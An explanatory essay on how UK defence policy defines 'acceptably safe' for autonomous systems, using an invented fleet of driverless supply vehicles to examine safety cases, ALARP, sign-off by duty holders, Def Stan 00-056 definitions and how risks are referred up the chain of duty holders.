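# "Acceptably safe" by duty-holder sign-off: acceptance criteria for autonomous systems in defence and other regulated fields

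## Safety claims, safety cases and residual risk

A safety claim is a statement that a machine or activity is safe enough for a specified use. Engineers make such claims about aircraft, power stations and forklift trucks, and now also about autonomous systems, which can make decisions without direct human control. In defence and other regulated fields, the usual wording is that the system is "acceptably safe". The main difficulty is deciding who must accept the system and on what basis. One possible basis is sign-off, a recorded decision by a named person with delegated authority. Roughly, a system would then be acceptably safe when it meets its safety requirements well enough for the responsible people to sign.

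Judging that idea requires a few terms, most of them older than autonomous systems, and an example. In the invented example used here, a military site runs twenty driverless supply vehicles between its warehouses, workshops and loading yard. Each vehicle operates for 2,000 hours a year, which gives a fleet total of 40,000 vehicle-hours a year. Nobody rides in the vehicles, but a vehicle could hit any of the fifty people who work or walk where the fleet drives. Each vehicle uses a camera and a machine-learned detector to detect people in its path, and it brakes when the detector reports one.

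### Hazard, risk and control

A hazard is a potential source of harm, as defined in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards. A two-tonne vehicle moving among pedestrians is a hazard even if it never hits anyone. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO and IEC break the probability down into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

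Suppose, for illustration, that people cross in front of the vehicles 200,000 times a year, a vehicle fails to stop once in a million crossings, and half the people in its path jump clear when that happens. That gives 200,000 × 0.000001 × 0.5, or 0.1 strikes a year. If one strike in ten kills, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year, or one a century. Observers can easily count crossings, but the failure rate is harder to establish because it can't be read from the design drawings.

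Controls are measures that reduce risk. The Ministry of Defence's glossary of safety terms, *Management of health and safety in defence*, ranks them from most to least effective: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. On the invented site, elimination might mean closing the vehicle routes to pedestrians, substitution might mean using lighter vehicles, and an engineering control might be a fence along the busiest stretch. Crossing rules are administrative controls. A high-visibility vest is protective equipment, but here it protects the wearer only if the vehicle's detector has been trained to recognise it. ISO/IEC justify this kind of ranking on the grounds that safety built into the design tends to last, whereas guards fail or people defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. They also warn that a control for one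 risk can create another, as when a vehicle that stops for every doubtful shadow eventually blocks an ambulance.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the chosen controls are in place. *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), the Ministry of Defence's policy on risk assessments and safety cases, warns that this risk may still be high even after the people in charge have reduced it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A risk is ALARP when any further reduction would take resources grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

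### Why "safe" implies a threshold

If some risk always remains, "safe" cannot mean free of risk. ISO/IEC therefore define safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", and they treat the popular reading, protection from all hazards, as a misunderstanding. They avoid the adjective where they can, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". The Ministry of Defence takes its glossary entry for "safe" from the Cambridge Dictionary ("Not in danger or likely to be harmed"), which gives an engineer nothing to measure. Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells employers in *Steps needed to manage risk* that nobody expects them to eliminate all risks.

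The UK courts have had to decide whether a "safe" workplace is an absolute standard or one that depends on the knowledge of the time. Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire factory from 1971, and for eighteen years the noise there ran between 85 and 90 decibels, which damaged her hearing. An official code of practice of 1972 recommended a limit of 90. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal read "safe" as an absolute, holding that what is objectively unsafe cannot change with time. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court overturned that reading by three to two. Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, held that a court assesses safety objectively but by the knowledge and standards of the time, and that one injury does not by itself prove a workplace unsafe. The two dissenters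 would have considered foresight only in deciding what was reasonably practicable, not in deciding what was safe.

Lord Mance drew on an earlier case about machinery. The UK Supreme Court judgment quotes Lord Hobhouse's words from that case: "There is no such thing as absolute safety. All safety is relative." Lord Hobhouse added that two people can legitimately disagree about whether a machine is safe. The US Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 1980, in a case about the federal workplace regulator's attempt to cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. According to the lead opinion, the regulator first had to find that workplaces were unsafe, and "safe" is not the equivalent of "risk-free".

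So a safety claim is incomplete unless it states a level of risk and the unit used to measure it. The choice of unit matters. The invented fleet's 0.01 deaths a year is one death per four million vehicle-hours. Spread evenly over fifty people, it is a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 for each of them. If only ten people made the same crossings, the expected deaths for the site would not change, but each person's chance would rise to 1 in 1,000. A threshold in deaths per vehicle-hour would not reflect that increase, because the rate per vehicle-hour is the same in both cases.

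Somebody has to choose the level and the unit. ISO/IEC list what may inform the choice, including the current values of society, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and cost-effectiveness, but none of these yields a number. ISO/IEC also say the level should be reviewed as technology and knowledge make improvement affordable. In Mrs Baker's case, a government department had set the figure, and the court let ordinary employers rely on it until the late 1980s. Two companies that understood the danger better than most were potentially liable from 1985, five years before the average employer.

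Acceptance criteria are less established for autonomous systems. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed method for arguing that such a system is "sufficiently safe", but assumes that an acceptable definition of that phrase already exists. Hawkins and colleagues leave the definition to others partly because people may tolerate a different level of risk from a driverless machine than from one with a driver, so matching the human safety record may not be the right standard. Autonomy also brings new risks, which somebody must weigh against its benefits, and ethical questions that engineering analysis does not answer.

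### From requirements to a safety case

A safety requirement is a condition that the design must meet to control a hazard. At 20 kilometres an hour, the supply vehicle covers about 5.6 metres a second. If its computer needs half a second to react and its brakes slow it by 3 metres per second every second, it travels 2.8 metres before braking starts and another 5.1 metres before it stops. For the vehicle to avoid hitting people, its detector must therefore report anyone in its path from at least eight metres away, plus a margin for wet ground. Hawkins and colleagues expect engineers to repeat this step at each level of the design, from the whole vehicle down to its components, and to keep every requirement traceable to the one above it.

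In a report for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) that offers templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe this translation as a substitution, in which the engineer replaces the claim that a system has some property with the claim that it meets a set of requirements. The substitution is legitimate only if the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. For example, a vehicle whose requirements about people cover only standing adults could meet them all and still run over a mechanic kneeling beside a pallet.

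A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The Ministry of Defence requires one when a system is too complex, novel or large for a single risk assessment to show that its risks are adequately controlled, but not for simple, routine work. Twenty driverless vehicles would surely need one. It would probably combine an equipment safety case for the vehicle itself, risk assessments for places such as the loading yard, and the site's operating procedures.

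Bloomfield and colleagues build safety cases out of claims, arguments and evidence. They point out that a top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test directly, so the engineer divides it into narrower claims until evidence can directly support or refute the lowest-level ones. For the supply vehicles, one claim might be that the detector reports a pedestrian at twelve metres in daylight. The evidence might be several thousand trial approaches, and the argument would explain why those trials resemble the real site. A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or to believe it is false. If everyone in the trials wore a high-visibility vest, the claim is in doubt. A log of the detector missing somebody at ten metres in good light is worse, because it suggests that the claim is false.

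A safety case applies to a "given use" in a "given environment", so it covers only the system's operating envelope, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which the system has approval. It does not support any claim about the vehicles on a public road, or in snow if the analysis did not cover snow.

### What changes when the machine has learned its behaviour

Much of the supply vehicle is ordinary machinery. Its brakes, battery and steering raise the same questions as any truck's, and Hawkins and colleagues design their method to run alongside an existing safety process instead of replacing it. Two other features of the vehicle cause the difficulty.

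One difficulty with a learned person detector is that nobody has fully specified its behaviour in advance. For a conventional safety device, such as a switch that cuts a forklift's motor when the driver leaves the seat, a designer writes down what should happen and a tester checks the device against that description. The developers of a learned detector instead show a program many labelled images and adjust its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody writes down what a person looks like, so a tester has no complete description to check against. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a wider "specification bottleneck", in which tests need criteria and formal proofs need stated properties, but the safety requirements for such systems are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten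 expectations.

The operating environment is also hard to specify. Hawkins and colleagues observe that no one can list every scenario a system might meet in an open setting such as an urban street. A fenced military site is easier to describe, though it is not fully closed. If engineers fail to identify something inside the operating envelope, they will neither assess nor control the risk it poses. For example, a description of an office that records doors but not their material will not show which ones are translucent, and some laser sensors cannot detect translucent doors. But adding detail everywhere soon produces too many combinations to analyse.

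The other feature is the absence of a human driver. A driver is a versatile risk control, who slows down near people unloading a lorry even though no document mentions the situation. Engineers rely on the driver to handle much of what they leave unspecified in a conventional vehicle. Some autonomous systems keep a human monitor who can step in, and Hawkins and colleagues advise that the developer must then state clearly who is responsible for what. Where there is no monitor, the machine itself has to detect that it has left its operating envelope and respond safely. Their method calls for a separate argument on this point.

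*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that the environment of these systems changes while they are in service, so a safety case must be maintained after its first approval. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, find gaps between the assurance that engineers can offer for AI-based autonomy and what they achieve for conventional safety-critical systems. They think a combination of new methods may help narrow these gaps. For now, anyone who accepts a learned system accepts more uncertainty than they would with a conventional one.

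### Three routes to acceptance

Engineers must show that certain conditions, called acceptance criteria, hold before anyone accepts a risk or a safety case. Who applies these criteria depends on the route.

- **Risk acceptance by an owner:** a person with authority over the activity decides that the organisation may take the residual risk, or passes the decision up the chain of command if the risk exceeds that authority.
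- **Regulator acceptance:** a body independent of the operator grants permission, an authorisation or a certificate.
- **Compliance with a standard:** the developer shows that the system conforms to a written rule or standard, each condition of which is a compliance criterion.

The routes often overlap. A manufacturer may use a product standard to satisfy a regulator, and ISO/IEC explain that the committee that drafted the standard may then already have assessed the risk from the hazards it knew about. That works well for helmets, but for novel technology Bloomfield and colleagues see a trend away from detailed conformance and towards high-level objectives, with a safety case to show that the developer has met them. This would give the developer of the supply vehicles more freedom in how to make the case and leave its readers more to judge.

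## The definition: requirements met, signed off and accepted

The safety case that Bloomfield and colleagues outline has a single top claim, that the system is acceptably safe. They define this to mean that all safety-related requirements have been "adequately met", to the point where the right duty holders can sign them off and "safety responsible personnel" can accept them, all in accordance with UK defence policy. Duty holders are named people whom the Ministry of Defence formally appoints to own the risks to life from an activity. Bloomfield and colleagues add that other fields may use other criteria, such as regulator acceptance or compliance, and that the engineer typically has to show that the risk is tolerable and ALARP. A risk is tolerable if it is worth taking for its benefit and somebody controls it and keeps it under review.

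The definition determines what an engineer who uses the report's templates has to prove, and almost every phrase in it leaves a choice open. It is one sentence in a 135-page report, though, and was probably not intended as a theory of safety.

### The wording

"Adequately met" is weaker than "met". Bloomfield and colleagues think it may be impossible to show with complete certainty that a learned system meets a requirement, even a clear one. They recommend setting a threshold of acceptability as clearly as possible, or fully justifying any shortfall. Engineers already do this to some extent when they list waivers and non-compliances and explain why overall safety does not suffer.

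Grammatically, "can be signed off" refers to the set of requirements. Elsewhere, Bloomfield and colleagues write of duty holders who review the residual risks and consider accepting the safety case. This is different from signing off requirements, because a duty holder might agree that the supply vehicles meet their braking requirement and still refuse the residual risk in the loading yard. The duty holders must also be "appropriate", presumably because different risks may need different levels of sign-off.

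The report's glossary does not define "safety responsible personnel". The phrase could plausibly mean the safety committee. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), an older edition of Defence Standard 00-056 (Def Stan 00-056), that committee reviewed and endorsed safety work. If the duty holder did not chair it, the committee made recommendations to the duty holder on matters such as whether a risk was ALARP. On this interpretation, the definition requires two separate acts by people who might disagree, and has no rule for settling the disagreement. For a similar dispute, in which the contractor and the duty holder could not agree that the evidence was sufficient, the 2007 standard required them to negotiate before an independent arbitrator.

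Bloomfield and colleagues cite the February 2017 edition of Def Stan 00-056 as their example of defence policy. The standard contains the ministry's requirements for its contractors' safety work.

### The argument beneath the claim

The top claim depends on the substitution of requirements for safety described earlier. Bloomfield and colleagues support it with three further claims: the requirements capture all the safety behaviour the system needs, the system meets them at deployment, and it will continue to meet them in service. The last two claims differ only in the time they cover, so the argument depends mostly on the first.

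That claim holds only if the requirements have the three properties named earlier, which Bloomfield and colleagues spell out.

- **Well-defined** requirements are, among other things, unambiguous, consistent, feasible and verifiable. An engineer can also trace each one back to a stated need and forward to a part of the design and a test. Machine learning makes the forward trace difficult, because a requirement may lead only to an entire neural network or a broad set of training data.
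- **Complete** requirements cover every hazard that the analysis has identified, along with the relevant law, policy and standards. The evidence might be a matrix that maps requirements to hazards. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that nobody can claim completeness with absolute assurance except in trivial cases.
- **Valid** requirements, once met, bring the risk of deploying and operating the system down to a level that is both tolerable and ALARP. Engineers have to specify acceptable levels for this, separately for people who work with the system and for everyone else nearby.

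A requirement can have one of these properties and lack another. A speed limit of 40 kilometres an hour is well-defined, but it would be useless on the invented site. With the reaction time and brakes assumed earlier, a vehicle at that speed needs about 26 metres to stop, but its detector is only required to report people within 12 metres. Requirements can also be invalid because they rest on a wrong assumption about behaviour. If the engineers assume that pedestrians always use the marked crossings, but the warehouse staff take a short cut, the vehicles can meet every requirement and still be dangerous.

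Bloomfield and colleagues say this structure is broadly similar to the three-part safety case common in UK defence, and cite the Ministry of Defence's *Land System Safety and Environmental Protection Defence Codes of Practice* (2017) as the example for land systems. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 argues that the design is safe, and Part 3 argues that the system stays safe through installation, maintenance, operation and monitoring.

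They expect problems with every part when the system is autonomous. It may be hard to write requirements that a system can be shown to meet, and to support the design argument with enough confidence. There may be no human operator to carry out the mitigations in service. Frequent updates also strain a review and sign-off process that engineers designed for slower change.

### What the definition was written for

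Bloomfield and colleagues had in mind a surveillance drone and an autonomous vehicle that carries equipment over reasonably well-managed ground (roads and grass, but not marsh or minefields). They assume both have only passive defences, such as armour plating, so there is "limited tension between operational needs and safety". The supply vehicles on the invented site closely fit the description of the equipment carrier. The templates may also suit other systems, but Bloomfield and colleagues exclude autonomous war-fighting capability and do not address the ethical and legal questions it raises.

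That exclusion makes the definition easier to defend. The duty holder for a supply vehicle weighs a small risk to staff against cheaper or quicker deliveries. With an autonomous weapon, somebody would also have to decide whose deaths count as a failure of safety, and whether the use of force was lawful. Signing off that the requirements are adequately met would not settle either question. Bloomfield and colleagues do suggest that the top claim could be "acceptably safe and principled", which would bring in some ethical matters, such as fairness and transparency.

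### Does a signature confer safety or record it?

The definition ties safety to sign-off without stating which depends on the other. On what might be called the conferring reading, the signature makes the system acceptably safe:

1. A system is acceptably safe when its residual risk is one that people may properly take.
2. No measurement settles which risks people may take, so somebody has to decide.
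3. Defence policy gives that decision to duty holders.
4. A duty holder makes the decision by signing.
5. Therefore the system becomes acceptably safe when the duty holder signs.

This has support in defence guidance. According to the Ministry of Defence's *SMP10. Safety Requirements and Contracts*, written for teams that buy equipment, only the duty holder can decide what levels of safety risk are tolerable in different circumstances.

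The recording reading starts from the requirements instead:

1. A system is acceptably safe only if it adequately meets requirements that capture all necessary safety behaviour.
2. Whether it does so depends on its brakes, its detector and the place where it runs.
3. A signature changes none of these.
4. Therefore a signature can only record that the system is acceptably safe, and the record may be wrong.

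Suppose a duty holder signs for the twenty vehicles on a Tuesday, then withdraws the signature on Thursday, when a technician discovers that the detector routinely misses people carrying large boxes. On the conferring reading, the fleet was acceptably safe for those two days, while on the recording reading it never was, and the duty holder made a mistake. The recording reading fits much better with how people talk about accidents. The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft had been signed before one of the aircraft caught fire in 2006 and all fourteen people aboard died. It would be strange to say that the aircraft was acceptably safe until the fire.

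The conferring argument's fourth premise is wrong because it treats two decisions as one. No test can show whether a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of death is low enough for the site's staff. But once someone has chosen that level, whether the fleet stays below it is a matter of fact, and a signatory can get that wrong.

This answer works only if the threshold for acceptable risk is set before the risk is estimated. A duty holder who sees the fleet's estimated risk and then picks a threshold just above it can hardly be mistaken, so the signature carries no information. Defence procedure offers some protection against this. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a later edition of Def Stan 00-056, the contractor evaluates risks against criteria agreed in a safety management plan, and the ministry must agree the plan before any safety work begins.

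A signature can confer permission. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk* (2017), a one-sentence clause of acquisition policy, bars products with safety risks that nobody has formally assessed, justified and declared tolerable and ALARP, "unless communicated and accepted by a Duty Holder". So a duty holder can apparently accept a risk without that declaration, perhaps because an operation is urgent. If sign-off itself made a product acceptably safe, such acceptance would do so without any demonstration of safety. It seems more accurate to describe the product as permitted but not shown to be acceptably safe.

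### The charge of circularity

Even so, the definition looks circular. A duty holder deciding whether to sign needs to know if the system is acceptably safe, but under this definition it is acceptably safe if duty holders can sign.

Other standards have a similar problem. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare the definitions in three standards that apply to self-driving vehicles. In UL 4600, "safe" means having an acceptable risk as defined by the safety case, and "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk determined in the safety case. The safety case is itself an argument that the system is safe. Koopman and Widen observe that this gives latitude to whoever writes the safety case. If Bloomfield and colleagues' definition is circular, it gives similar latitude to whoever signs the safety case.

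Defining acceptable risk by society's judgement avoids the circularity but gives engineers no criterion they can test against. ISO 26262, a standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts". The Ministry of Defence's *ALARP Leaflet* (2013) likewise counts a risk as acceptable when society will take it without further mitigation, and warns that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable". In the leaflet's terms, a system whose risk is tolerable and ALARP is only "tolerably safe".

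The better reply relies on the word "can". Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that duty holders *can* sign, not that they have signed, so a system could be acceptably safe before anyone signs, just as sugar is soluble before it dissolves. But a careless or pressured duty holder might sign for almost anything, so the word helps only if it means that a duty holder could *properly* sign, given the evidence and the policy. This reading adds a condition about evidence, because nobody could properly sign for a fleet that nobody had assessed.

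Whether a signature is proper depends mostly on the requirements branch, which sets conditions whether or not anyone signs. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. The robotaxi would have met a requirement to clear the road after a collision. But a set of requirements that allowed it to move without first locating the injured person would still be inadequate, even if someone signed it off.

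Some circularity remains. Requirements are valid if they make the risk tolerable and ALARP, and according to the 2023 standard "only accountable persons can judge" whether a risk is both. An accountable person is someone with the power to make executive decisions about safety; in military aviation the ministry gives this judgement to an aviation duty holder or an accountable manager. The validity of the requirements therefore seems to depend on the person who signs them off. But that person can still be wrong, just as a jury can convict an innocent person even though only a jury can convict in a jury trial. The difficulty is greater for tolerability than for guilt, because part of the question is what level of risk to allow, and the duty holder has a choice about that. This is another reason to fix the criteria early.

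### Dependence on local policy

A second complaint is that the definition takes its standard from UK defence policy, so the same vehicle could be acceptably safe in one country or year but not in another. The policy does change. The 2023 edition of Def Stan 00-056 changed "should" to "shall" in its contractor requirements. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence land safety and environmental regulations* have replaced its earlier land-system documents, including the series that contained the 2017 code. The ministry's *JSP 815 Defence Safety Management System Guidance Framework* (2026) reached version 1.3 in September 2026.

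Some of this dependence on policy is harmless, because the acceptable level of risk should change with technology and knowledge. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge the dependence when they allow for other criteria in other fields. A claim that a system is "acceptably safe" is therefore incomplete unless it names the policy and the edition. Policy also limits how far standards can drop abroad. Where UK law does not apply, the ministry complies with the host nation's law and aims, so far as is reasonably practicable, for outcomes at least as good as UK law requires.

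The more serious worry is that policy might be inadequate for the technology. In 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues found few standards for autonomous and learned systems, and most of those were unproven. They warned that an engineer could comply with all the available guidance and still not know whether it covered good practice. The 2023 standard has notes on these systems. For example, a contractor who cannot trace a requirement into learned software must provide an alternative argument that the system implements it. This is sensible, but the signatory must still judge whether the argument is good enough. Following policy can therefore be necessary for a proper signature without being sufficient.

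### How much "adequately" has to carry

If "adequately met" just means "met well enough for a duty holder to sign", the definition is circular again. "Adequately" needs a test that is independent of the sign-off, and the example requirements from Bloomfield and colleagues suggest one. Their acceptance criterion for a requirement to conform to safety law and standards is that engineers justify every non-compliance and demonstrate that it does not affect the system's safety.

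That is demanding. It suits a missing document or an outdated test procedure, but a shortfall in detection clearly affects safety unless something else compensates. Suppose trials show that at dusk the detector reliably reports people only from six metres, not twelve. At 20 kilometres an hour the vehicle needs almost eight metres to stop, so the shortfall could kill someone. If the site limits the vehicles to 15 kilometres an hour at dusk, the stopping distance drops to about five metres, which leaves a margin of one metre. The detector still fails its original requirement, and the engineers can keep the safety claim only by restricting it to operation with the lower speed limit at dusk. Bloomfield and colleagues insist that the risk owner must be told clearly about any such limitation.

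The 2023 standard imposes a similar discipline by requiring the contractor to highlight each requirement that the evidence does not show to be met, and to justify the gap. Where evidence falls short, the safety case report must give the rationale for operating the system anyway and the ways of mitigating the residual risk. If the contractor has no rationale, the matter should go to the ministry and the accountable person. These rules don't define "adequately" in advance, but they make the people who rely on the word explain any gaps in the evidence.

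The definition is harder to apply to a proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues. They suggest that a novel system might operate early, under limitations, partly to build confidence that its risk is tolerable, provided the increased risk during that period is itself acceptable. The duty holder would then sign before the evidence for full operation exists, in order to obtain that evidence. This could be reasonable for a few vehicles on a quiet route, but the signature would cover only the trial, and it would be misleading to call the whole fleet acceptably safe because of it. Bloomfield and colleagues advise considering not deploying at all if nobody can find practicable controls that demonstrably make the risk tolerable and ALARP.

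### How Def Stan 00-056 defines "safe"

The defence standard that Bloomfield and colleagues cite has its own definition of "safe", which has changed considerably. The 2007 edition defines a system as safe when its risk "has been demonstrated" to be ALARP and either tolerable or broadly acceptable, and when the system meets the relevant prescriptive safety requirements. A broadly acceptable risk is low enough to tolerate without demonstrating that it is ALARP. The 2023 edition, which a standards catalogue lists as the Ministry of Defence's current one, has a much shorter definition: "Freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm."

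The new wording refers to harm instead of risk. Under a literal reading, a dangerous system that had not yet hurt anyone might count as safe, but that is unlikely to be the intention, because the rest of the standard deals with risk to life. More importantly, demonstration was part of the meaning of "safe" in 2007 but no longer is in the 2023 definition. Safety is now an outcome, and the safety case is a separate argument for it.

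Three versions of the supply fleet show the differences. The first has a low enough risk, but nobody has assessed it. The second has the same risk and complete evidence, but nobody has signed it off. The third has been signed off, but its safety case omits a serious hazard.

| Definition | Low risk, not assessed | Low risk, evidence complete, unsigned | Signed, serious hazard missed |
|---|---|---|---|
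| Ministry of Defence, 2023 | Safe | Safe | Not safe |
| Ministry of Defence, 2007 | Not safe | Safe | Not safe |
| Bloomfield and colleagues, recording reading | Not acceptably safe | Acceptably safe | Not acceptably safe |
| Bloomfield and colleagues, conferring reading | Not acceptably safe | Not acceptably safe | Acceptably safe |

On the recording reading, the 2021 definition gives the same answers as the 2007 standard. Both have the drawback of treating "unsafe" and "unproven" alike. A duty holder who refuses to sign for an unassessed fleet has not found it dangerous, and the engineers need to know which problem they have. The 2023 wording distinguishes unsafe from unproven. It also leaves the contractor in a slightly awkward position, because the contractor must argue in the safety case that the vehicles are safe, while an accountable person in the ministry must judge whether their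 risk is tolerable and ALARP.

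## Duty holders in UK defence and the risks they may accept

The 2021 definition relies on the signature of a duty holder, a post that exists only where defence policy creates it. The Ministry of Defence introduced duty holding in aviation after the Nimrod Review of 2009 and has since extended it to certain activities in every part of defence. Its current rules, in *JSP 815 Element 5* (2026), set out who may sign for a risk to life and to whom the risk is referred when that person cannot accept it.

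### When an activity has a duty holder

Ordinary defence work has no duty holders. Commanders and managers handle its risk assessments, and the Ministry of Defence requires them to refer any risk above the level they may accept to someone more senior. Duty holding becomes compulsory when a regulation requires it, as in military flying. It also becomes compulsory when a senior leader judges that a military activity is justified but carries a credible and reasonably foreseeable risk to life, and that the usual legal arrangements or controls are inadequate without extra safety management.

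In a footnote, the Ministry of Defence reserves the term "risk to life" for activities with "a high probability" of killing someone. This presumably means activities in which death is likely if something goes wrong. Read literally, the footnote would exclude nearly all military flying, because most flights cause no deaths.

On the invented site, the twenty supply vehicles are expected to cause one death a century. A leader might reasonably conclude that a safety case, risk assessments and crossing rules are enough. The site would then have no duty holder, and nobody could give the sign-off that Bloomfield and colleagues' definition requires. But the leader might instead decide that the usual controls are inadequate for a machine-learned detector, which would be a good reason to appoint a duty holder. Suppose the leader appoints the site's commander as duty holder for the daily running of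 the fleet.

### A different duty from the employer's

Outside defence, "duty holder" commonly means a statutory duty holder, a person or body with a duty under health and safety law. The Ministry of Defence warns, though only in a footnote, that its own duty holding "must not be conflated" with duty holding under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The two duties differ in ways that make confusing them dangerous.

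The Act requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees so far as is reasonably practicable, and the employer owes a similar duty to other people whom its work may affect. The duty applies whether or not anyone has written a letter of appointment. Leaders apply defence duty holding to selected activities in addition to the employer's duty, not in place of it. A commander who confused the two might think that an activity without a duty holder carried no legal duty, or that appointing a duty holder discharged the employer's duty.

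The two also differ in where they apply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex C* (2026), the Act does not apply outside the UK, with limited exceptions, but the employer's common-law duty of care has no geographical limit. Duty holders keep their responsibilities for forces deployed abroad.

The distinction is slightly less clear in aviation. The Military Aviation Authority regulates UK military flying. Its regulation on the role of aviation duty holders, *RA 1020*, describes them as personally and legally accountable for the safe operation of their aircraft. The Authority adds that this does not absolve other commanders of their duties under common law and the 1974 Act.

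### Four tiers of duty holder

The ministry divides defence into four top-level areas, and the Ministry of Defence sets out four levels of duty holder within them.

| Tier | Who usually holds the post | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | The head of one of the four areas: the Chief of the Defence Staff, the Permanent Under Secretary, the National Armaments Director or the Chief of Defence Nuclear | Nobody separately: the role comes with the job |
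| Senior | The chief of a military command, such as the Army | The executive duty holder |
| Operating | In aviation, a two-star officer with flying experience | The senior duty holder |
| Delivery | In aviation, usually the commander of an air station | The senior or operating duty holder |

The executive tier applies only to the specific activities that leaders have placed under duty holding. Each person appointed below that tier must formally accept a letter of appointment. The senior duty holder sets the level of risk that the two lower tiers may hold, within any regulatory limits, so a site commander can sign only for risk up to that level.

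Aviation rules name three levels of duty holder, starting with the senior duty holder. They also separate duty holding from command more sharply than the ministry's general policy, under which duty holders ordinarily sit within the chain of command. The Military Aviation Authority describes two parallel chains with "a degree of beneficial tension" between safety and delivery. The chain of command directs what the aircraft do, but it must not try to influence duty holders in their safety responsibilities. This rule is probably hard to follow when the same officer has a place in both chains.

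### The conditions for a meaningful signature

The Ministry of Defence lists ten principles of duty holding. Several restate the rules on when it applies, the four tiers and the letters of appointment. The principles on competence, money, the power to stop activity and access to a superior directly affect whether a duty holder's signature is meaningful.

A duty holder must have formal training and be competent for the role. Under the general policy, appointees should take a generic course within three months of appointment, or within six if they applied in time but could not get a place. A new duty holder could therefore sign for a risk before taking the course. In aviation, which is stricter, operating and delivery duty holders should complete their course before they start, and the regulator must endorse each one on evidence of qualifications, experience and training. The Military Aviation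 Authority treats experience as a flight supervisor as essential. This experience prepares duty holders well to judge aircrew fatigue or bad weather, but less well to judge a detector's training data, for which they would have to rely on expert advisers.

The principle on money requires responsibility, accountability and budgetary power to be aligned. A site commander who answers for deaths in the loading yard but cannot pay for a fence is signing for a risk without the means to reduce it. The ministry concedes that organisations cannot always align all three. The senior duty holder must then make sure that the duty holder at least has the "necessary influence" to get the risk reduced.

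Under the aviation rules, a duty holder who thinks a budget cut will undermine safety should object formally, and the objection stays visible in the planning process for as long as it stands. It can be overruled, but a named person of at least two-star rank or equivalent must own that decision. Even then, according to the Military Aviation Authority, the decision "cannot oblige" the duty holder to accept the risk, so the duty holder can still refuse to allow the flying.

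To refuse a risk, duty holders must have the authority to pause or cease an activity within its operating envelope once its risk is no longer ALARP and tolerable. The principle includes the words "if appropriate" because a duty holder on operations may be unable to stop something critical to the mission. The requirement is clearer in routine aviation, where duty holders should cease flying if they cannot demonstrate that a risk to life is ALARP and tolerable, even without proof of danger.

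Duty holders must also have direct access to the duty holder above them, and the role does not depend on rank. This lets them bypass an intermediate manager who does not want a problem escalated. For example, if the site commander's line manager has promised that the driverless fleet will save money, the commander can still take the risk directly to the operating duty holder.

### How a risk moves upward

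A risk's owner must refer it to someone more senior if it is ALARP and tolerable but too large for the owner's authority. The more senior person then owns the risk. The owner must also refer it upward if nobody at their level can make it ALARP and tolerable, in which case the activity itself is in question. The Ministry of Defence also requires referral when it is unclear whether the controls are adequate. Such uncertainty is likely to be common with learned systems.

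Suppose mechanics in the loading yard often kneel beside pallets, and a technician finds that the detector sometimes misses them in that position. The site commander wants to move the mechanics to a separate yard but has no money to build one. The risk would then be referred from one duty holder to the next as follows.

1. **Delivery duty holder.** The site commander pauses the vehicles in the yard, records the reasons, and passes the risk to the operating duty holder.
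2. **Operating duty holder.** This officer may be able to pay for the second yard. If so, the risk may become ALARP and tolerable, and the vehicles can restart. If the remaining risk is within the level set by the senior duty holder, the operating duty holder can own it. Otherwise it goes up again.
3. **Senior duty holder.** A senior duty holder who considers that nobody can make the risk ALARP and tolerable has the delegated authority and the legal responsibility to stop the activity. The area's management board normally handles such risks, and it may send them through wider defence governance in search of money or a change of priorities.
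4. **Executive duty holder.** If the risk still cannot be made ALARP and tolerable, the head of the area takes it to the Secretary of State for Defence. The same applies to a societal risk or a material risk to life. When time is too short for the normal route, the senior duty holder may go to the Secretary of State directly.
5. **Secretary of State.** The activity should stop in the meantime, unless there is an "overwhelming and previously ministerially endorsed operational imperative". The ministry's director of safety must know that the risk has gone this far.

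Passing the risk upward can bring in someone able to do what the site commander could not, although it does not make the detector any better at seeing kneeling mechanics. A second yard may be beyond the commander's budget but still reasonably practicable for the ministry, so a risk that the commander sees no way to reduce may not be ALARP.

The exception in the last step is narrow because ministers must already have endorsed the imperative, so a duty holder cannot keep the vehicles running in the hope of later approval. A supply fleet at a depot in Britain would hardly ever qualify, since people could drive the lorries for a few weeks. However, the rule says that the activity "should stop", and the Ministry of Defence uses "should" for good practice and "must" for compulsory requirements. The senior duty holder's legal responsibility to stop the activity is the stronger obligation.

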